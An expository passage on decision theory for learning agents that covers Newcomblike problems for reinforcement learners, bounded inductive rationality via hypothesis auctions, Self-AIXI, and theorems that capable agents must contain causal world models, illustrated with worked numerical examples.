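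Ordinary conditional beliefs and counterfactuals can recommend different acts when a predictor, a hidden common cause, or a bet about the past or the laws of nature makes an act strong enough evidence about something it doesn't influence. With a common cause, whether they differ depends on how well the agent knows itself. Two smokers may have the same gene, craving and chance of cancer. The one who notices the craving can rely on ordinary conditional beliefs, but the one who doesn't will give up smoking for no benefit unless they know that smoking isn't the cause.

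## Can an agent learn to act well without asking counterfactual questions?

An agent can use conditional beliefs or counterfactuals to predict what an option will bring before taking it. If it faces the same choice many times, it can also try each option and remember what it got.

The simplest agent of this kind keeps one number for each bill, its estimate Q of what that bill pays. When it takes a bill and receives r, it changes the estimate for that bill to

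Q + α(r − Q)

where α, the learning rate, is between 0 and 1. If α is one half, the new estimate is halfway between the old one and the latest payment. The agent takes the bill with the higher estimate, except that it occasionally explores. Suppose both estimates start at zero and the agent takes the five when they are equal:

| Day | Bill taken | Estimate for the five | Estimate for the ten |
|---|---|---|---|
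| 1 | Five | $2.50 | $0 |
| 2 | Five | $3.75 | $0 |
| 3 | Ten (exploring) | $3.75 | $5.00 |
| 4 | Ten | $3.75 | $7.50 |
| 5 | Ten | $3.75 | $8.75 |
| 6 | Five (exploring) | $4.38 | $8.75 |
| 7 | Ten | $4.38 | $9.38 |

This agent has no model of itself or of the clerk. It can't prove anything about its own program, so Löb's theorem can't mislead it. On day 2, its estimate for the ten is as wrong as any spurious counterfactual, but taking the ten once is enough to change its behaviour.

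The method works because the choice comes up repeatedly, the agent explores (with the risks we have already seen), and the clerk keeps paying the same amounts. If the clerk stopped paying for tens, an agent with a learning rate of one half would switch to the five after about two days without payment. If the agent instead kept a plain average of all payments for tens, and the first thousand had been $10, it would need about a thousand days to switch. But a high learning rate makes the agent overreact to chance. And if the payments depend on facts the agent can see, it has to try both bills under every combination of those facts.

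### When payments depend on the agent's habits

A stable setting also means that nobody responds to the agent's policy. *Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments* (Bell, Linsefors and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a self-driving car that decides at random each day whether to drive carefully or aggressively. The car learns that careful driving prevents accidents and adds little time to the trip. But once thousands of cars always drive carefully, people find out and start cutting in front of them. The car's experiment didn't measure the effect of being known as a careful driver, because other drivers didn't know which way it had chosen to drive each day.

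In their version of Newcomb's problem, the predictor knows the agent's policy but not what it will do on a given day. If the policy takes one box with probability p, the opaque box contains 10 with probability p and is otherwise empty. The transparent box always contains 5. The expected reward is 10p for taking one box and 10p + 5 for taking both, so the policy earns 5 + 5p on average, which is highest when p is 1. But this agent, like the exploring agent that received a bonus for being expected to take the five, finds that one act always earns 5 more than the other. It learns to take both boxes and earns 5 instead of 10.

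Bell and colleagues call a policy ratifiable if every act it takes has the highest expected reward, given that the agent follows that policy. They prove that such a learner can settle only on a ratifiable policy if it tries every act infinitely often, its estimates become accurate for any policy it settles on, and it takes the act with the highest estimate more and more reliably. If another act had a higher expected reward under that policy, the learner would eventually discover this by exploring and switch.

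As before, the outcome changes if the predictor can also predict the agent's exploratory choices. Bell and colleagues point out that Newcomb's problem is then an ordinary learning problem, and the agent learns to take one box if the predictor is accurate enough.

A ratifiable policy can be poor even without a predictor. Suppose an agent and a copy with the same policy each choose A or B. They get 2 each if both choose A, 1 each if both choose B, and nothing if they differ. If both habitually choose B, an agent that tries A gets nothing, because its copy still chooses B. Both may keep choosing B forever, although they would get twice as much if both chose A.

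Some learners never settle on a policy. In a problem called Death in Damascus, Death will be in Damascus or Aleppo tomorrow, and the agent wants to be in the other city. Death knows the agent's policy and goes to each city with the same probability as the agent. The best policy is to toss a fair coin, which gives the agent an even chance of survival. But an agent that nearly always goes to the city with the higher estimated value can't randomize evenly. If it keeps going to Damascus, Death goes there too, so the estimate for Damascus falls until the agent switches to Aleppo, where the same thing happens.

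A learner can avoid these sudden switches by making the probability of each act rise smoothly with its estimated value, and gradually increasing its preference for the best act. Bell and colleagues tested this on a version of Death in Damascus in which meeting Death in Aleppo is half as bad as meeting him in Damascus. The best policy there is to go to Aleppo two thirds of the time, and the learner reliably found it if it increased that preference slowly enough. They also constructed a problem with three options in which even this kind of learner almost surely never settles on a policy. The only ratifiable policy is to choose each option with equal probability, but whenever the learner gets close to it, its updated estimates tend to push it away again.

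Bell and colleagues' last example is rock-paper-scissors against an opponent who plays each move as often as the agent does. A win is worth 1, a draw 0 and a loss −10. The agent wins as often as it loses, so its best policy is to play the same move every time and always draw. But if it always plays rock, it discovers that paper wins, and once it usually plays paper, it discovers that scissors wins. In simulations, the agents kept cycling through the moves, and the cycles grew longer as the agents accumulated more past results to outweigh. Bell and colleagues conjecture that the cycling never stops, but they have not proved it.

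An agent could instead keep an average payoff for each *policy*, and follow each one long enough for others to adjust to it. In the Newcomb example, it would record 10 for always taking one box and 5 for always taking both. According to Bell and colleagues, earlier studies usually found that such learners end up with the policy that evidential decision theory recommends. The agent still has to test the policies fairly, which is harder than it sounds.

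### Rules that promise a reward

Suppose the agent picks one of two numbers each day and receives it as its reward. On odd days the numbers are 0.2 and 0.4, and on even days they are 0.6 and 0.9. One rule is to take the larger number. Another is to take the smallest number above one half, or the larger number if neither is above one half. If the agent happens to test the first rule only on odd days and the second only on even days, it records averages of 0.4 and 0.6 and concludes that the second rule is better.

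In *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality*, Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer (2023) argue that for any fixed testing schedule, some sequence of problems can bias it in this way. Testing at random would remove the bias, but they don't think a theory of rational choice should require an agent to randomise. Their solution is to define a hypothesis as a program that, for each decision, recommends an option and promises a reward between 0 and 1. The rule of taking the larger number can promise 0.4 on odd days and 0.9 on even days, so a low reward on an odd day doesn't count against it.

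The agent also estimates, for each decision, how much it will receive. It is rational in their sense if it meets two conditions:

1. In the long run, its estimates don't exceed its rewards on average.
2. If a hypothesis promises more than the agent's estimate infinitely often, the agent must have good reason to reject it. It must test the hypothesis infinitely often by taking the option it recommends, and the total of reward minus promise over these tests must fall without limit.

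In the choice between the two bills, let $10 be a reward of 1 and $5 a reward of 0.5. Suppose the agent always takes the five and estimates 0.5. The hypothesis "take the ten, and you will get 1" promises more than that every day, so the agent has to test it. Each test yields a reward of exactly 1, so the total of reward minus promise stays at zero. The second condition therefore allows the agent to reject this hypothesis only finitely many times, and from then on its estimate must be at least 1. The first condition then requires its average reward to approach 1, which it can achieve only by taking the ten nearly every day.

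Because the agent never took the ten, a rich trader in the market for logical claims could preserve the belief that the ten pays nothing. That can't happen here, because a hypothesis can influence the agent only by predicting a reward for the option it recommends. If a hypothesis recommends the five because the ten is supposedly worthless, the agent may follow it for a while, but the agent still has to test the rival hypothesis that predicts a higher reward.

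Oesterheld and colleagues leave the rewards of untaken options undefined, and they explain why with an example. Option A pays one half, while option B pays 1 if the agent's program takes A in this problem and nothing otherwise. A logically omniscient agent that knew it would take A would value B at 1, and so would take B instead. If it knew it would take B, it would value B at nothing and take A. Their learner avoids this loop by testing hypotheses that each recommend an option and predict its reward. The hypothesis that recommends A and predicts one half is always right, while any hypothesis that recommends B and predicts more fails every test, because B pays nothing when the agent takes it. The agent therefore takes A nearly every time, without having to decide whether B would have paid 1.

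The usual way to assess a learner, by its regret, does compare its reward with what other options would have paid. In one of their versions of Newcomb's problem, where p is again the probability of taking one box, the expected rewards are:

- One box: 1/4 + p/2
- Both boxes: 1/4 + p/2 + p/4

An agent that always takes one box receives 3/4, but its regret is 1/4 because taking both would have paid 1. An agent that always takes both boxes receives only 1/4 but has no regret, so minimising regret leads to the lowest reward. People who would take both boxes can answer that the first agent really did leave money behind, but anyone who wants a theory of how to earn as much as possible has reason not to use regret as the measure.

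Oesterheld and colleagues show that their agent learns to take one box if doing so reliably pays more. This requires the predictor to fill the box even when the agent takes one box only as a test. A predictor that can run the agent's program can foresee these tests, because they don't have to be random.

### An auction for control, and what it costs

To show that such agents can exist, Oesterheld and colleagues construct one that holds an auction among hypotheses before each decision. Each hypothesis bids the reward it promises, or all its wealth if it has less. The highest bidder pays its bid, the agent follows that bidder's recommendation, and the bidder collects the resulting reward. The agent uses the winning bid as its estimate of the reward.

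The table shows how this could work for the two bills. The first two hypotheses recommend the five and promise 0.5 and 0.9, and the third recommends the ten and promises 1. They start with wealth of 0.5, 1.2 and 0.6.

| Round | Three bids | Bill taken | Reward | Winner's new wealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5, 0.9, 0.6 | Five | 0.5 | 0.8 |
| 2 | 0.5, 0.8, 0.6 | Five | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 3 | 0.5, 0.5, 0.6 | Ten | 1 | 1.0 |
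| 4 | 0.5, 0.5, 1.0 | Ten | 1 | 1.0 |

The second hypothesis loses money whenever it wins, because it promised too much. By round 3 it can no longer outbid the third hypothesis, which keeps its promise and stays in control.

A hypothesis that starts with nothing also needs a way to get tested, so each one receives a small allowance in every round. In the paper's example, the i-th hypothesis on the list receives 1/(n × i²) in round n. Each hypothesis receives an unlimited amount over time, but the total handed out per round shrinks towards zero. Since the agent's total overestimation can't exceed the total allowance handed out so far, its average overestimation per round also shrinks towards zero.

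The wait can be extremely long. Suppose the first hypothesis on the list recommends the five and bids 0.5. A hypothesis that recommends the ten has to save more than 0.5 to outbid it, which takes 51 rounds if it is third on the list and about 3 × 10^21 if it is tenth. A more generous allowance would shorten the wait but give bad hypotheses more money to waste. The paper's guarantees concern only the long run, so they don't cover a bounded agent's early decisions.

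Oesterheld and colleagues prove that the agent also needs more computing time than the hypotheses it considers, though only slightly more. If a hypothesis had enough time to compute the agent's next action, it could always recommend a different one and predict a reward of 1 for it. That prediction would always exceed the agent's estimate, and the agent would never test it. The agent can therefore properly test only hypotheses that need less computing time than it does.

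The tests can also lead to large losses. The agent can't dismiss a high promised reward as absurd without testing the hypothesis behind it, even if the recommended action is jumping off a roof. The theory also covers only the reward for the current decision, so an agent following it may take ten dollars today and lose a hundred tomorrow as a result.

An agent that avoids counterfactual rewards still uses conditionals. "Take the ten, and you will get 1" is a conditional about an option the agent may reject. The agent compares such promises before it chooses, so it needs counterfactuals in the modest sense of evaluating options it won't take. But the promise need not be true or false on days when the agent rejects the ten, because the agent judges the hypothesis only by the days when it followed that hypothesis.

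### Predicting one's own future acts

These learners don't need to predict their own actions. Catt and colleagues proposed an agent that does, called Self-AIXI, in "Self-Predictive Universal AI" (2023). Hutter's AIXI evaluates an act by searching through everything it might do afterwards, whereas Self-AIXI learns to predict what it will do. It has one mixture of hypotheses about its environment and another about its own policy. It evaluates an act by the reward it expects if it performs that act now and then behaves as it predicts. "Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games" (2025) compares this to human planning, since we plan without knowing which strategy we will end up following.

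For example, suppose the right door leads to $7 and the left door leads to a room with the two bills. The agent thinks it has a 60% chance of taking the ten once in the room. The left door is then worth 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 5 = $8, so it goes left. In the room, it compares the bills directly and takes the ten, which makes it more confident that it will take the ten next time. But if it had started at only 30%, the left door would have been worth $6.50, so it would have gone right and never found out that it makes good choices in the room.

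Self-AIXI therefore needs to explore, as *Universal AI maximizes Variational Empowerment* (2025) also notes. The original argument that Self-AIXI eventually acts optimally relied on assumptions that *A Model-Free Universal AI* (2026) calls unjustified. That paper proposes having the agent occasionally act at random, and shows without those assumptions that it then becomes nearly optimal in the long run.

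Even Levi's objection doesn't apply to predicting later choices, since he objected only to predicting the choice one is making now. Self-AIXI still has to compare its current options, and there are different ways to define their values. According to the paper on limit-computable grains of truth, one definition would make Self-AIXI a causal rather than an evidential decision theorist for its next step. So the agent's ability to predict itself doesn't determine what kind of conditional it should use.

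*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) goes further by having agents predict their own actions and observations as parts of the same universe. Such an agent is uncertain about itself in the same way it is about the rest of the world. It can therefore reason about other agents that run similar algorithms, which the paper says leads to forms of cooperation impossible for agents that treat themselves as separate from the world.

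For example, an agent playing the Prisoner's Dilemma with the payoffs we used for FairBot might think there is a 90% chance that its opponent, a similar agent, will do the same as it does. Cooperating is then worth 0.9 × 2 = 1.8, and defecting is worth 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 3 = 1.2. The agent needs no logical counterfactuals to reach this result, but it must stay uncertain about what it will do. A causal decision theorist will also object that the agent's act doesn't influence its opponent.

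### Must a capable agent have a model?

Several theorems seem to show that learning without a model has limits. Richens and Everitt (2024), in *Robust agents learn causal world models*, consider an agent that keeps making good decisions when someone changes its environment, even though it knows only what changed and gets no practice under the new conditions. They prove that anyone who can see how the agent would act after each possible change can work out the environment's causal structure.

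A simple case shows how. Suppose we don't know how often tens are forged, but an agent acts as well as possible given the true frequency f. It takes the ten whenever the chance of a forgery is below one half. We tell it that someone will replace the ten with a forgery with probability q and otherwise leave it alone. The chance of a forgery is now q + (1 − q)f. We raise q until the agent switches to the five. If this happens at q = 3/8, then

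3/8 + 5/8 × f = 1/2

so f is 0.2. The agent never told us this number, but its choices revealed it.

With enough questions of this kind, Richens and Everitt can reconstruct the causal graph and the probabilities of all the variables that affect the agent's reward, except in a few finely tuned cases. If the agent's choices are slightly worse than the best ones, the errors in the reconstructed probabilities grow in proportion to the shortfall. Conversely, a good causal model is enough for an agent to choose well after any such change.

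The proof assumes that the agent can cope with changes to every variable in the environment, and that its decision affects its reward but not the environment. It therefore covers a doctor who only makes diagnoses, but not one who treats patients. *Agents Robust to Distribution Shifts Learn Causal World Models Even Under Mediation* (Ceriscioli and Mohan, 2025) extends the result to agents whose actions change their environment.

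Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, vary the agent's goals instead of its environment. The environment has finitely many states, all of which the agent can observe and reach. Its rules don't change over time. The agent can pursue any goal made up of at most n steps, and succeeds at least 1 − δ times as often as the best possible agent. If P is the true probability that an act leads from one state to another, we can recover it from the agent's policy with an error of at most

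√( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

For P = 0.5 and δ = 0.1, the error is at most about 0.105 when n is 51 and about 0.011 when n is 5,001. For any δ below 1, the error shrinks to zero as n grows, so even an agent that often fails at long tasks must contain an accurate model. But the model may miss rare events, because the error can be large compared with a small P.

The proof again uses choices between two bets. Suppose a clerk sometimes refuses a torn ten-dollar bill. We give the agent the goal of presenting one a hundred times, and it must bet at the start either that the clerk will accept the bill at most k times or that he will accept it more than k times. If the agent bets on "more than k" for every k up to 69, and on "at most k" from 70 onwards, we can infer that the clerk accepts torn tens about 70% of the time.

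Richens and colleagues also prove that the result fails for agents that care only about the immediate outcome. Even if such an agent always acts optimally, we can't use its policy to narrow down any single probability. For example, if it wants to be paid today and presents the ten rather than the five, we learn that the clerk is at least as likely to accept the ten, but either probability on its own could still be anything from 0 to 1. The agent that averages its payments and Oesterheld and colleagues' agent both aim only at the current reward, so the result doesn't show that either needs a model.

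Nayebi (2026), in *What Capable Agents Must Know*, replaces the requirement that the agent do well on every goal with the weaker one that it do well on average, and allows it to choose at random. He starts from the fact that an agent can't often choose the wrong bet without paying for it when one bet is much better. If one succeeds 80% of the time and the other 20%, choosing the worse bet in a tenth of cases reduces the agent's success by 7.5%. For an average shortfall of δ, the average error in the recovered probabilities is at most

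t/√n + δ/c + a term that shrinks like 1/n

Here c = 4γ/(1 + 2γ) and t = √((1 + 2γ)/(1 − 2γ)), where γ can be any number between 0 and 1/2. With γ = 1/4, a shortfall of 1% and n = 10,000, the first two terms add up to about 0.03. The exception for n = 1 still applies.

Nayebi also considers agents that can't see the full state of their environment. We may then be unable to recover the hidden probabilities, because environments that work differently can produce the same observations. But to do well on a suitable range of prediction tasks, the agent must still remember enough to distinguish between pasts that lead to different predictions.

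### A model of the environment, not of the agent's program

The model in these theorems covers acts that the agent never chooses. If we can recover what the clerk does with each bill, we can recover what would happen if the agent took the five, even if it always takes the ten. So a flexible agent with long-term goals must have information that answers some questions about options it doesn't take. Nayebi shows that if the agent's acts work as interventions, these answers belong to the second level of Pearl's hierarchy.

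The theorems don't establish a need for the third level. Nayebi proves that even perfect knowledge of what each act tends to lead to doesn't generally determine what a different act would have led to on the same occasion. For example, an agent can choose perfectly without knowing whether the clerk tosses one coin for both bills or keeps a coin for each. The exception is an environment without chance, where the result of each act is fixed.

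A policy can encode a model without the agent ever planning with it, as Richens and colleagues emphasise. A large enough table of goals and responses would pass their test without ever comparing two options. The theorem would still apply, because whoever or whatever filled in the table needed the information in the model.

Above all, these theorems assume that the agent is outside its environment. Richens and Everitt consider changes to every variable except the agent's own decision. Richens and colleagues assume that what happens next depends only on the current state and act, so the agent is like Alexei playing his video game. In Bell and colleagues' version of Newcomb's problem, by contrast, the chance that the opaque box is full depends on the agent's policy. So there is no single probability to recover from the agent's choices, and a table of what each act leads to changes with the policy.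 An agent could pass all of Richens and colleagues' tests without knowing what a copy of its program would do if the program returned a different answer, because nothing in their environments depends on a copy.
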